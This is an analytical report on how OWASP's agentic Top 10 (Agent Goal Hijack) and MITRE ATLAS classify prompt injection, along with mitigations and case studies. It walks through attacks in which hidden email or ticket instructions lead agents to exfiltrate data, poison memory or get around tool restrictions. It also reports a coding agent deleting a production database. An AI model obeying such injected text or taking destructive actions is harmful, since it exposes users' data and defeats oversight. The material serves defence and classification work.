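OWASP named the attack Agent Goal Hijack after its result, because an agent can turn one injected sentence into a series of actions. The attack usually gets in the same way as any other prompt injection. OWASP introduced the name in December 2025 as ASI01, the first entry in a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, and kept LLM01 for prompt injection in its list for LLM applications. An attack on an agent can therefore have two, and sometimes more, OWASP identifiers.

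### What changes when the model can act

A simple chatbot answers a message and stops, while an agent works in a loop. The model receives a task, chooses a tool to call, gets the tool's result as further input, and chooses again until it treats the task as finished. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats against agents, names planning, memory and tool use as three core capabilities. Each of them lets injected text do more harm.

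Suppose the user asks the email assistant to reply to a supplier about a late delivery. The assistant opens the supplier's latest email and plans to find the order, check the delivery date and draft a reply. The email also contains a hidden instruction, presented as company policy, to include the contracts with competing suppliers in every reply, so the assistant adds that step to its plan. Following the altered plan, it searches for the contracts, opens them and attaches them. Each action looks like normal office work to a filter that examines it alone.

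If the assistant saves the false policy as a note, it may apply that policy to another supplier next month. It could also tell the company's purchasing agent that the policy has changed. A filter on incoming mail can't protect the purchasing agent, because that agent never reads the supplier's email. A message from a colleague's assistant also seems more trustworthy than one from a stranger.

Some agents review their own work before continuing, which OWASP calls reflection. This review might catch the false step, but it depends on the same model and possibly the same altered plan. OWASP includes self-evaluation among the things an attacker can change.

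### The threat guide of 2025

OWASP first published the guide on 17 February 2025. The quick reference in the review *Agent Security* lists 15 agentic threats from OWASP, numbered T1 to T15. Version 1.1 of the guide, from December 2025, has 17. The additions appear to be T16, abuse of the protocols that connect agents, and T17, supply chain compromise. Version 1.1 still contains a passage saying that it introduces no new supply chain threat because the LLM list already covers it, so OWASP didn't revise the rest of the text thoroughly.

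ASI01 derives directly from T6, Intent Breaking and Goal Manipulation. In version 1.1, OWASP attributes T6 to "the lack of separation between data and instructions", the explanation it had left out of its 2025 entry on prompt injection. OWASP says T6 extends prompt injection because an attacker can plant objectives that shift an agent's reasoning over a long period.

T6 has five scenarios. An attacker might add small sub-goals one at a time, so that the agent drifts from its task while each step still looks logical, or might order a chatbot to ignore its instructions and chain several tools to send out data. Hidden instructions might arrive in a tool's output. An attacker might also corrupt the way an agent learns from experience, or trap it in endless self-analysis.

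The order to ignore instructions is very close to Riley Goodside's 2022 prompt, except that the agent has tools. The endless self-analysis doesn't fit the heading well, because the attacker only stops the agent from finishing its original goal and doesn't give it a new one. The gradual drift is the best reason to treat goal hijacking as a separate threat, since a tester who sends one hostile message and reads one answer would miss it.

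T1, Memory Poisoning, covers false or malicious information in an agent's memory. In one scenario, an attacker keeps repeating a false pricing rule to an AI travel agent until it records chartered flights as free. In another, a false refund policy enters memory that several agents share. T2, Tool Misuse, covers harm done with tools the agent has permission to use, as when a booking system reserves 500 seats instead of one.

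These three OWASP threats overlap. In one scenario under Tool Misuse, an attacker injects a prompt that changes the agent's goal, and the agent then runs a malicious command. Another scenario under Tool Misuse begins with false information in memory. An analyst could just as reasonably file the first under T6 and the second under T1.

### The Top 10 for Agentic Applications

OWASP (2025) released its Top 10 for agentic applications on 9 December 2025, after work by more than 100 contributors. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, say the project had already covered excessive agency but wanted to cover agent security in more depth. They present the entries as a response to incidents and cite a named case for six of the ten.

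| Entry | What goes wrong | Case named at the launch |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker redirects the agent | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool harmfully | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent gains or inherits too much authority | None |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An outside component changes the agent's behaviour | GitHub MCP exploit |
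| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs harmful code | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False information affects later decisions | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An attacker forges or alters agents' messages | None |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through linked agents | None |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person trusts an agent's bad advice | None |
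| ASI10 Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its intended function | Replit |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues call these risks the "lived experience" of early adopters rather than theoretical. That is fair for Replit, whose coding agent deleted a production database, but less so for Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant. An attacker got a destructive prompt into a published version of Amazon Q, but according to the threat guide the prompt failed to run as intended.

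### What ASI01 covers

Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose writer sat on the list's review board, quotes the definition of ASI01, which covers attackers "manipulating an agent's objectives, task selection, or decision pathways". Their routes include prompts, deceptive tool output, malicious files, messages between agents and poisoned outside data. The entry's examples include instructions hidden in web pages, documents and calendar invitations.

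Sotiropoulos (2026), in the slides *Agentic Security*, describes goal hijacking as steering the agent "toward someone else's objectives". His example is a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. A stranger's email contains a hidden request for the full conversation and earlier attachments, and Copilot sends them out when the user asks for a summary.

That is ordinary indirect prompt injection, and it doesn't require a long plan, lasting memory or a second agent. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated a similar attack with their mock email assistants in 2023. So the best-known example of ASI01 does little to show why agents need a separate entry, although the definition also covers attacks that develop over many steps.

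The definition also requires an attacker, a condition OWASP had removed from LLM01 a year earlier. If an agent obeys the colleague's harmless request to forward an email to the whole team, that is still prompt injection under the current LLM list, but it isn't goal hijacking, because nobody attacked the agent. It fits ASI02, tool misuse, better. OWASP defines that as an agent using a legitimate tool "in an unsafe or unintended way" within its privileges, which can happen without an attacker.

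#### How it differs from tool misuse and memory poisoning

By these definitions, ASI01 applies when an attacker changes what the agent is trying to do or how it decides, ASI02 when the agent uses a permitted tool harmfully, and ASI06 when someone corrupts stored context that the agent will use later. A single attack can meet all three. In the supplier example, the hidden policy changes the task (ASI01), the assistant attaches the contracts to an email (ASI02), and the saved note affects next month's reply (ASI06).

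Sotiropoulos's example of tool misuse shows how an attack can begin without changing the agent's goal. An agent has a tool that accepts requests such as "clean old items". An attacker's input tricks the agent into treating valid records as old, so it deletes them. The agent's goal is still to clean out old items, but it is wrong about which ones are old. The agent then sends the affected data to an outside address, which cleaning doesn't require, so the attack now looks like goal hijacking too.

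### The mitigations for ASI01

Velida's *Preventing Agent Goal Hijack in AI Agents* covers nine mitigations from the entry, several of which he tries on Biotrackr, his agent for answering questions about his Fitbit data. Three largely repeat the LLM01 advice: developers should treat all natural-language input as untrusted and pass it through the LLM01:2025 safeguards, give tools only the privileges they need and require human approval for serious actions, and clean data from connected sources. The 2025 LLM list also included periodic adversarial testing, but ASI01 adds that testers should check whether the agent can return to its original goal.

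The other five depend more on the idea of a goal:

- Developers should lock the system prompt, so that nobody can change the agent's priorities without review and approval.
- Before a serious action or a change of goal, the application should compare what the user wants with what the agent is about to do, and stop the action if they differ.
- Developers should consider an "intent capsule", a signed record that ties the agent's goal, limits and context to each round of its work.
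- The application should log the agent's activity, give the current goal a stable identifier where possible, and raise an alert when behaviour departs from the usual pattern.
- Companies should include agents in their programmes for detecting insider threats, because an authorised employee can also try to redirect one.

Locking the system prompt is a sensible defense against people who can edit it, but the stranger's email works by adding text that the model reads after the unchanged prompt. Velida loads his prompt once when the program starts, so a user can't change it during a conversation but can still try to persuade the model to disregard it.

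The intent capsule has a similar limit. A signature can prove that the recorded goal is still "summarise this thread", but not that the model is pursuing it. The system also has to compare each action with the goal. A fixed rule can do this reliably in simple cases, for example by blocking all outgoing mail during a summary. For a vaguer request, such as "deal with this supplier", another model may have to judge whether an attachment is appropriate, and an attacker may fool that model too.

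Monitoring works best when the attack causes unusual activity. Velida suggests an alert if an agent that normally makes one to three tool calls per turn makes more than ten. That could catch an agent working through a whole archive, but the EchoLeak variant might need only one search and one email, which is within the normal range.

Biotrackr's most reliable protection is that its tools can only read data, so a hijacked agent can't delete Velida's health records. He also limits each request to 365 days or 50 records, and code rejects invalid dates. A hijacked agent could still mislead him. His example is a heart-rate entry whose name tells the agent to report all data as normal. To prevent this, his tools return structured data without free text, which is practical for step counts but much harder for email.

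### Where one list ends and the other begins

In Invicti's account of the 2026 lists, a model moves from the LLM list to the agentic one when it can both call tools and keep memory between sessions. Akto's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* gives a looser test. It lists goals, tools, delegated permissions, memory and coordination between agents, but joins them with "or", so any one could be enough.

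If a shop's support chatbot has no tools and keeps no memory between conversations, a customer who gets it to promise a discount has used prompt injection, and OWASP's agentic list adds nothing to that classification. The shop may still lose money if a member of staff honours the promise.

A retrieval assistant is harder to classify. In one version, the application's code searches the company's documents before every answer, and the model is a component that receives the text. In another, the model uses search as a tool, choosing when to search and what to search for. An attacker can plant the same false instruction in a document in either version, and the employee may get the same wrong answer. Invicti's test puts both versions on the LLM side if neither keeps memory, while Akto's could put the version with the search tool on the agentic side.

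OWASP is inconsistent about whether problems with retrieval-augmented generation belong on its LLM list or its agentic list. In the threat guide, it treats them as basic LLM issues and refers readers to the LLM list. But the agentic entry ASI06 includes poisoned retrieval stores, so an application that only fetches documents can fall under it if its store is poisoned.

Suppose a coding agent reads a bug report with hidden instructions, downloads and runs a script, and saves a note to use it again. The agent acts and remembers, so it passes either test. ASI01 covers the redirection, ASI05 the script and ASI06 the note. LLM01 still applies, because the 2026 definition counts tool output and persistent memory as inputs.

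The LLM list also covers actions directly, under excessive agency. In OWASP's press release for the 2026 edition, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says that with real tools and permissions, "the failure shows up in what it does". He is praising the LLM list, but his description would fit the agentic list equally well.

So the boundary is useful for deciding what to read, but much less useful for classifying an attack. Products also move across it. The retrieval assistant could become an agent when its maker adds memory and a button for emailing the answer. OWASP says in its threat guide that developers can write agents as LLM applications, and that agents' autonomy ranges from fixed workflows to decisions left entirely to the model. A team whose product falls in that range needs both lists, and OWASP has expanded the mappings between them in the 2026 edition.

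### The case for the new name

The name changes what a tester looks for. Someone testing for prompt injection may stop once an odd instruction changes the model's answer, while testing for goal hijacking requires following the agent until it finishes and checking whether the user's task required each action. Pillar Security's *Goal Hijacking / Intent Manipulation* describes a poisoned web page that shifts an agent's understanding of its task over several turns until the agent wires money to an attacker. The security team sees only legitimate-looking tool calls, and no single message has to look suspicious either.

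ASI01 also covers attacks that contain no instruction. For example, a compromised tool might return a false report that the usual supplier has closed, leading the purchasing agent to order from the attacker's company instead. This attack fits LLM01 awkwardly because Respan's and HackerDNA's accounts of the LLM list tie prompt injection to instruction-following, but it clearly fits ASI01's wording on deceptive tool output and decision pathways.

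The word "goal" is too narrow for that case, though. The purchasing agent still has its original goal of ordering supplies and has only made a bad decision about where to buy them. One of Sotiropoulos's slides calls the entry "Agent Behavior Hijack", which is apparently an earlier name and would have matched the definition better.

Speakeasy's *The OWASP Agentic Top 10, explained* defends the wider reorganisation. It says the LLM list's single entry on excessive agency covers what the agentic list divides into goal hijack, tool misuse, unexpected code execution and rogue agents, and that each of these needs a different kind of enforcement. This is partly right. Isolating the environment where code runs protects against a malicious script but doesn't stop the agent from sending an email it has permission to send. Least privilege, however, helps with all four.

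The agentic list adds a related principle, "least agency", which Aikido explains as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. For example, an assistant might have permission to send mail but be able to do so only after the user asks it to send a particular message. Under least privilege alone, a developer might grant the permission without deciding when the assistant may use it.

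### The case against it

OWASP now has several names for almost the same attack. Besides LLM01, T6 and ASI01, there is Agent Goal and Instruction Manipulation, the last of ten agentic risks on a list from OWASP's project for scoring the severity of AI vulnerabilities.

| Source | Redirected goals | Misused tools | Corrupted memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat guide, version 1.1 | T6 | T2 | T1 |
| Agentic Top 10 | ASI01 | ASI02 | ASI06 |
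| Scoring project's list | Risk 10 | Risk 1 | Risk 6 |
| Related 2025 LLM entries, according to the threat guide | LLM01 | Mainly LLM06 | LLM04 and LLM08 |

People already apply these labels differently. Slides from the AI Agent Security Summit describe an attack on an agent that approves invoices. The agent correctly refused an invoice when the attacker argued with it, then wrongly approved one when the attacker appealed to its goal of processing invoices quickly. The slides file this under LLM01, system prompt leakage and T6, but call LLM01 a "bit of a stretch". The attack fits OWASP's 2025 definition of LLM01, since a user's prompt changed the agent's behaviour in an unintended way. The slides' comment suggests that some practitioners still associate prompt injection with crude orders to ignore instructions.

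Security companies also disagree about how the two lists fit together. Speakeasy puts unexpected code execution under the old heading of excessive agency. Lakera's *Risk Evolution* instead traces it to improper output handling, and divides prompt injection between goal hijack and memory poisoning. Both mappings are defensible, but companies that use different ones to convert old records will get different totals.

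OWASP has classified the same incidents differently. The December 2025 version of the threat guide lists both Amazon Q and Replit as examples of supply chain attacks. The launch post from the same month lists Amazon Q as an example of tool misuse and Replit as an example of a rogue agent, even though Sotiropoulos and colleagues say they had synchronised the guide with the Top 10. Amazon Q could reasonably have both labels, since the attacker tampered with the product in order to misuse its tools. Replit is a poor example of a supply chain attack, because in OWASP's description the agent deleted the database without anyone tampering with a component.

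Having several labels for the same attack can distort incident counts. Suppose a database receives 90 reports of agents that followed hidden text, and each is filed under one label: 30 under LLM01, 30 under ASI01 and 30 under ASI06. A search for LLM01 will find a third of the cases. If every report instead gets all three labels, adding up the totals will give 270 incidents. OWASP's incident data already placed prompt injection far below its rank in the practitioners' vote, and splitting its records among more headings could widen that gap even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

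Responsibility could also split in a large company, where one team may check applications against the LLM list while another runs agents and uses the agentic list. ASI01 refers developers back to LLM01 for input safeguards, so the agent team may assume that the application team has checked every document. The application team may in turn assume that the agent team checks every action. The supplier's email could then get past both teams, even though each followed its own list.

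Adversa AI's *OWASP ASI01 — Agent Goal Hijack* answers these objections best by treating prompt injection as a technique and goal hijacking as an outcome. A report could then record both, with LLM01 as the technique and ASI01 as the outcome. The distinction isn't perfect, because poisoned data can also cause a hijack and ASI01's definition itself lists techniques, but it works well for most attacks that begin with hidden instructions.

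Duration and severity are worth recording, but an analyst can't use them to choose between the two identifiers. Adversa AI's comparison table is less convincing because it separates the attacks this way. In the table, prompt injection affects a single response in one interaction, while goal hijacking persists and compromises the whole workflow. OWASP's own examples contradict both descriptions, since the 2026 LLM01 entry for prompt injection includes persistent memory and the EchoLeak variant of goal hijacking ends after one summary.

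The name "goal hijacking" is therefore useful when a team designs or monitors an agent, because it draws attention to actions the team can check and block. It improves incident records only if the database has separate fields for cause and outcome. If there is only one field, "prompt injection" is the safer label for an attack that began with injected text, because it identifies the weakness the attacker will use again.

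## How does MITRE ATLAS classify prompt injection?

MITRE ATLAS has one technique for prompt injection, LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051), with three sub-techniques called Direct, Indirect and Triggered. OWASP gave the attack a second name for agents, but MITRE kept the one technique and added others for what the attacker does before and after the injection. In the July 2026 release of the ATLAS data, the injection is one in a sequence of techniques that make up the attack where the stranger's email gets an assistant to forward a message from the user's bank.

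### The technique and its place under Execution

In MITRE's definition of prompt injection, an adversary crafts malicious prompts that cause a model "to act in unintended ways". According to MITRE, these prompts often make the model ignore some of its original instructions and follow the adversary's instead, and the effects can last for a whole session.

Like OWASP's 2025 definition, MITRE's doesn't specify whose intentions count. This weakness matters less in ATLAS because the definition requires an adversary. The colleague's harmless request to forward an email therefore isn't prompt injection in ATLAS, which catalogues attackers' actions and has no obvious category for accidents.

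MITRE files prompt injection and its three sub-techniques under the Execution tactic. It already did so in the April 2025 release, which Trend Micro's *MITRE ATLASとは何か* (2025) describes. The fit is awkward because MITRE describes Execution as an attempt to run "malicious code embedded in AI artifacts or software", while an attacker's email may contain only English. The placement still makes sense by analogy, since a model that follows the attacker's instructions does much the same for the attacker as a computer that runs the attacker's program.

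MITRE also writes that an injection can be "an initial access vector", but it doesn't list the technique under the Initial Access tactic, which instead includes techniques for delivering the prompt. This is defensible because delivery and injection are different events, and a defender can stop either one. A stranger's email containing the prompt can sit in an inbox for a month before a model reads it, and the model may then ignore it.

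### Direct, Indirect and Triggered

MITRE ATLAS classifies a prompt injection as Direct when the adversary injects the prompt as a user of the model, and as Indirect when the prompt arrives through "a separate data channel", such as text or multimedia from a database or website.

The attacker in a Direct injection may be impersonating the legitimate user. MITRE notes elsewhere in ATLAS that an attacker with a user's stolen API keys can inject prompts directly into that user's conversations, in which case the owner of the keys is the victim.

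In MITRE's *Triggered* injection, the adversary uses a user action or an event in the victim's environment to set off a prompt that may already be hidden there. For example, a stranger submits a ticket through a company's public help desk on Monday, with an instruction hidden in white text at the bottom. No model reads the ticket until Friday, when an employee marks it as urgent. This starts an agent that reads the ticket, searches the customer database and sends a reply. The agent follows the hidden instruction and includes other customers' records in its reply to the stranger.

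Direct and Indirect describe the channel that the prompt came through, while Triggered describes what caused the agent to read it, so one injection can be both Triggered and Indirect. The ticket attack is both, because the ticket reached the agent through a separate data channel. Read literally, Triggered covers nearly every indirect injection, because a user who asks for a summary of the morning's mail has also performed an action that sets off the attack. MITRE could have avoided the overlap by recording the trigger as a separate property of an injection.

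The Triggered sub-technique is most useful for attacks with no user present. Some agents start work whenever an email arrives, so an attacker can send one at three o'clock on a Sunday morning, when nobody is there to notice an odd summary or refuse a confirmation. A related technique, Activation Triggers (AML.T0084.002), covers finding out which emails, documents or messages start an agent. MITRE limits Triggered to agentic AI, whereas Direct and Indirect also apply to other generative AI.

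ATLAS has another technique for timing, Delay Execution of LLM Instructions (AML.T0094). It covers a prompt that the model reads now but follows later, such as one that begins "If the user submits a new request". In the help desk attack, the delay comes before the agent reads anything. A defender who scanned the agent's input on Monday could find a delayed instruction but would miss the waiting ticket, because it isn't part of the input yet.

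### From writing the prompt to stealing the data

The table follows an extended version of the stranger's attack on the email assistant. It omits the "AML." prefix from all the identifiers. The last column gives MITRE's label for the evidence behind each technique. Demonstrated means somebody has shown the technique working on a realistic system, and Realized means an attacker has used it in a real incident.

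| What the attacker does | ATLAS technique | Tactic | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the prompt | LLM Prompt Crafting (T0065) | Resource Development | Realized |
| Hides it in an email | LLM Prompt Obfuscation (T0068) | Defense Evasion | Demonstrated |
| Gets it into the inbox | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (T0093) | Initial Access, Persistence | Demonstrated |
| Gets the model to follow it | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (T0051.001) | Execution | Demonstrated |
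| Makes the assistant use its tools | AI Agent Tool Invocation (T0053) | Execution, Privilege Escalation, Lateral Movement | Demonstrated |
| Plants a false note for later | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory (T0080.000) | Persistence | Demonstrated |
| Spreads the prompt to other assistants | LLM Prompt Self-Replication (T0061) | Persistence | Demonstrated |
| Sends the bank's message out | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (T0086) | Exfiltration | Realized |

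A real attack can skip steps or reorder them, and one action can fall under two techniques. For example, when the assistant forwards the bank's message, its call to the send-mail function is both tool invocation and exfiltration.

**Preparation.** The attacker may revise the prompt until it works consistently, and can learn about the target first. In MITRE's example, the attacker asks an agent which tools it has. The attacker may also discover the special characters that an application uses to separate outside text from the user's request (AML.T0069.000). An attacker would need these characters to forge an "end of email" marker.

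MITRE's list of ways to hide the prompt includes white text, images, Base64, and the metadata of photos, audio files and documents.

**Delivery.** ATLAS has different names for the same planted sentence, depending on where the attacker puts it:

- In an email, shared document or support ticket, it is Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application.
- In the documents that a RAG application searches, it is RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070).
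- On a website that an agent visits for its user, it is Drive-by Compromise (AML.T0078), a name that MITRE took from attacks on web browsers.
- In another data source that an agent's tool reads, it is AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099).
- In the description or output of a malicious tool, it is AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110).

These distinctions are useful because different people control these places, though MITRE accepts that some of the distinctions overlap. A company can screen incoming support tickets and restrict who edits its documents, while a malicious tool is a problem with a supplier. MITRE also separates a tool that passes on somebody else's malicious data from one that is malicious itself, since removing the tool solves only the second problem.

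Some tool poisoning involves no prompt injection. In one of MITRE's examples, an email tool sends the requested message but secretly adds the attacker as a blind-copy recipient. The tool's code adds the recipient, so the attack would work even if the model never followed injected instructions.

Once the model follows the injected prompt, the attacker can use any tool the agent has, including tools that ordinary users can't reach. MITRE also describes an agent opening a special link that makes another installed application act, which may skip the usual confirmation. Developers could easily miss this route, even if they require approval for every listed tool.

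An attacker who wants to keep control can write to the assistant's memory. Users normally add to that memory in conversation, such as by asking the assistant to remember a preference, so an injected sentence can add to it too. The related sub-technique Thread (AML.T0080.001) covers instructions that stay in one long conversation. If several people share an agent in a Slack channel, one person's malicious message can affect the agent's later answers to everyone else.

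Self-replication is how the email worm that Greshake and colleagues demonstrated spread from one assistant to the next.

To exfiltrate data, the attacker can hide it in an email the assistant sends, a document it edits or a customer record it updates. For assistants without tools for these actions, MITRE has LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077), which covers stealing data by putting it in an image's URL.

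### What the evidence labels mean

MITRE added the labels, which it calls technique maturity, to its data in September 2025. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels:

| Label | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Feasible | The technique has worked in a research or academic setting |
| Demonstrated | It has worked in a red team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system |
| Realized | A threat actor has used it in a real incident |

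The labels describe the kind of evidence for an attack, not how often it happens or how much damage it does. The Realized label requires only one incident, but successful demonstrations don't count toward it. An attack with no known incidents could also have happened without anyone reporting it.

MITRE labels LLM Prompt Injection and its Direct sub-technique Realized, but labels the Indirect and Triggered sub-techniques only Demonstrated. These labels can mislead people who use them to plan defences. Cunningham and Dotter report that the ATLAS website now has a maturity filter to help users prioritise threats. A team that kept only Realized techniques would keep Direct and drop Indirect, even though strangers' emails are a greater threat to an email assistant with honest users than the users themselves.

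The label for Indirect may also be out of date. Under a technique for evading analysis environments, MITRE cites a Check Point Research report on malware containing a prompt injection meant to evade AI detection. An AI scanner would receive that prompt through a separate data channel, the file it is inspecting, so this looks like an attempted indirect injection by a real attacker. MITRE may have left the label unchanged because it wants evidence that the injection worked, but its definition of Realized requires only use.

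The labels for system prompts are more clearly inconsistent. Extract LLM System Prompt (AML.T0056) is labeled only Feasible, while a sub-technique for discovering a model's system prompt (AML.T0069.002) is labeled Demonstrated. MITRE puts them under different tactics because the first covers stealing a prompt for its commercial value and the second covers studying it to plan an attack. But anyone who has discovered a system prompt on a realistic system has also shown that an attacker can extract one. A low label in ATLAS is therefore weak evidence that a technique is impractical.

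### How the classification grew

ATLAS added its first language-model techniques in October 2023, including LLM Prompt Injection with its Direct and Indirect forms, LLM Jailbreak, and LLM Plugin Compromise. MITRE worked with Microsoft on the expansion and based the new material on incidents that users and researchers had discovered that year. In one, a malicious website could use a ChatGPT plugin to take over a chat session and steal its history.

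The creation dates in the July 2026 data show what MITRE added afterwards:

- **March 2025:** techniques for crafting and hiding prompts, RAG poisoning and self-replication. The first mitigations for generative AI arrived on the same day.
- **September 2025:** techniques for attacks on agents, including memory poisoning and exfiltration through tools. MITRE developed them with Zenity and renamed LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation.
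- **October and November 2025:** prompt infiltration, Triggered, delayed instructions and tool data poisoning. MITRE also added a tactic, Lateral Movement, for attackers who go from one system to another.
- **2026:** the use of a victim's own agent as a channel for sending commands (January), and tool poisoning (March), which MITRE divided into three sub-techniques in July.

The date for Triggered is uncertain. MITRE's changelog lists it among the additions of September 2025, but its creation date in the current data is 4 November 2025. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 14 new agent techniques in the update with Zenity. The changelog lists 15, and all except Triggered are dated 30 September in the current data, so Triggered accounts for the difference. Perhaps MITRE announced it with the others and finished it later.

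The number of techniques is a poor measure of new threats. Trend Micro counted 68 in the April 2025 release, while MITRE gave 66 for September 2025, even after adding seven techniques and eight sub-techniques. MITRE had probably merged or reclassified some older techniques, unless the two counted differently. The total then rose to 84 in November, according to Vectra AI, and to 101 by August 2026.

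MITRE also retires or replaces identifiers. The July 2026 data have no AML.T0058 or AML.T0104. An analyst should record the ATLAS release alongside each identifier, or a colleague may search for a technique that no longer exists or has a different name.

#### Who decides what goes in

Anyone can propose a technique, mitigation or case study for ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter say Secure AI, a project that began in 2024, made this easier by introducing new submission workflows. Sixteen organisations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and Siemens, contributed to the phase that ended with the April 2026 updates. That phase helped produce more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, over 10 mitigations and over 20 case studies.

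MITRE makes the final selection, and Cunningham and Dotter give no criteria for it. The evidence labels imply a minimum, since even Feasible requires that the technique has worked in research. A purely hypothetical attack should therefore not qualify. But the labels don't specify when a new variant deserves its own entry, which can be difficult to judge, as Triggered shows.

Contributors with money and research staff probably have more influence on ATLAS than individuals do. For example, Zenity, which contributed to the September 2025 update, sells protection for agents and benefits when a respected catalogue lists many ways to attack them. The attacks can still be real, and few people outside such companies have studied them as closely. Published acceptance criteria would make Zenity's influence easier to judge.

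### What developers can do with the mitigations

MITRE lists mitigations in a separate part of ATLAS and links them to the techniques they counter. PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of the data, includes AI Telemetry Logging among the mitigations for LLM Prompt Injection. The table shows it alongside six others whose descriptions in the July 2026 release are relevant to the attack.

| Mitigation | What it involves | Use to an application's developer |
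|---|---|---|
| Generative AI Guardrails (M0020) | Checking prompts, retrieved text, output and tool calls | High for permission checks, lower for text filters |
| Generative AI Guidelines (M0021) | Giving the model rules, usually in the system prompt | Easy to add, but the model may disregard them |
| Generative AI Model Alignment (M0022) | Training the model to behave as intended | Low for those who can't train the model |
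| AI Telemetry Logging (M0024) | Recording inputs, outputs, decisions and tool use | High for investigation, none for blocking |
| Human In-the-Loop for AI Agent Actions (M0029) | Having a person approve actions | High for rare, serious actions |
| Restrict AI Agent Tool Invocation on Untrusted Data (M0030) | Limiting tools once the model has read untrusted text | High, at some cost in convenience |
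| Input and Output Validation for AI Agent Components (M0033) | Checking data that enters and leaves tools | High where the data have a fixed format |

MITRE's Guardrails mitigation covers both classifiers that estimate whether a text is malicious and fixed rules that reject forbidden tool calls. The category is so broad that two companies could both claim it even if one were far better protected, so a buyer should ask which checks a product makes.

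The entry also links to AI Telemetry Logging incorrectly, as M0021 instead of M0024. M0021 is the identifier for Guidelines.

MITRE presents guidelines as most effective when combined with guardrails, which is sensible because models often disregard their instructions. For alignment, it lists training methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it. Developers who rent a model can at least choose one that is more resistant to prompt injection. Those who train a model further should retest it, because MITRE warns that fine-tuning can remove behaviour it learned earlier.

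Logging would let the email assistant's developer find out which email caused the theft and which messages left the mailbox. It should cover the agent's intermediate steps and tool calls, because the final summary may look normal. But the logs will contain copies of private mail, so the developer has to protect them as carefully as the mailbox.

The most useful mitigation against indirect prompt injection is to restrict tools once untrusted text has entered the model's context. MITRE suggests blocking automatic tool calls at that point or asking the user to confirm them, which is similar to David C's rule about lowering a model's privileges.

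ATLAS also records a way around this mitigation. Some applications restrict tools only for the turn in which the untrusted text arrives, so a delayed instruction can tell the model to wait for the user's next message, when the tools are available again. The developer should keep the restriction for as long as the email remains in the conversation. If the assistant saves a note based on the email, the note should carry the same restriction into later conversations. It also helps to follow MITRE's separate advice on memory, which is to record the source of every update and keep earlier versions that developers can restore.

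In its mitigations for agents' permissions, MITRE advises that an agent acting for a user should never have permissions that the user lacks. This would stop the assistant from opening the finance director's mail, but it wouldn't protect the bank's message, which the user is allowed to read and forward. To protect that message, the developer has to give the assistant fewer permissions than its user, following the principle of least privilege, which MITRE includes in the same entry.

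MITRE has done less to connect prompt injection with D3FEND, its catalogue of defensive techniques. D3FEND matches attacks with defences through artifacts, which are files, messages and other objects. Its page for prompt injection lists no artifacts and invites readers to contribute some. Security teams that choose their defences through D3FEND will have to use the ATLAS mitigations instead.

Guidance and tools for testing those mitigations are at least becoming more practical. In July 2026, MITRE added a detailed entry on AI red teams, which advises testers to cover the whole system, including its memory, tools and human workflows, and to retest after fixes. Cunningham and Dotter also describe code for simulating prompt injection against a company's chatbot, with a choice of models. MITRE plans to release the code publicly and connect it to Caldera, its tool for automating simulated attacks.

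## What do the ATLAS case studies show about attacks on deployed systems?

The case studies show that researchers have made prompt injection work against many real products, including some from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They contain almost no evidence of criminals doing the same. In the July 2026 release of the ATLAS data, at least 22 of the 68 cases use prompt injection, and 21 of those are exercises by researchers. In the remaining case, an unknown attacker put a prompt injection in malware, but the injection failed on the models researchers tested.

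### How a case study records an attack

MITRE gives each case a summary, an actor, a target and a date, then breaks the attack into steps. Each step has a description, a technique and the tactic it served. MITRE also labels each case as an incident or an exercise, which in practice means that researchers or testers carried it out. Incident entries also name whoever reported the attack.

The oldest case of prompt injection in ATLAS involves MathGPT, a public website that used GPT-3 to answer maths questions. GPT-3 was poor at exact calculation, so the site had it turn each question into a Python program, then ran the program and displayed the result. In January 2023, Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp typed in requests for programs that had nothing to do with maths.

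| Step | What happened | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stumpp read up on typical injection prompts | Reconnaissance |
| 2 | He used the site and began to suspect that it ran whatever code GPT-3 wrote | AI Model Access |
| 3 | He wrote prompts to test this | Execution |
| 4 | He confirmed it with a harmless program that printed a greeting | AI Attack Staging |
| 5 | The injection gave him a way into the system | Initial Access |
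| 6 | He ran his own choice of code through the site's Python interpreter | Execution |
| 7 | He displayed the server's environment variables, including the site's secret key for GPT-3 | Credential Access |
| 8 | He could have used the key to spend the site's GPT-3 budget | Impact |
| 9 | He had the site run a program that never ended, and it stopped responding | Impact |

Environment variables are settings that a program gets from the computer it runs on, and developers often keep secret keys in them. The attacker submitted the injection through a question box open to anyone. The injection was harmful because the site ran the model's generated code on a server that held the key.

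After Stumpp reported the attack, the teams behind MathGPT and Streamlit, the platform it ran on, filtered certain prompts and replaced the key. Replacing the key made any stolen copy useless, but the filter was a weaker fix because an attacker can reword a prompt. If the site had run the generated code in a separate environment with a time limit and no secrets, neither the theft nor the endless program would have done much harm.

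The eighth step is hypothetical. MITRE often ends a case study by describing what an attacker could have done next, so a step tagged Impact doesn't prove that anyone suffered a loss.

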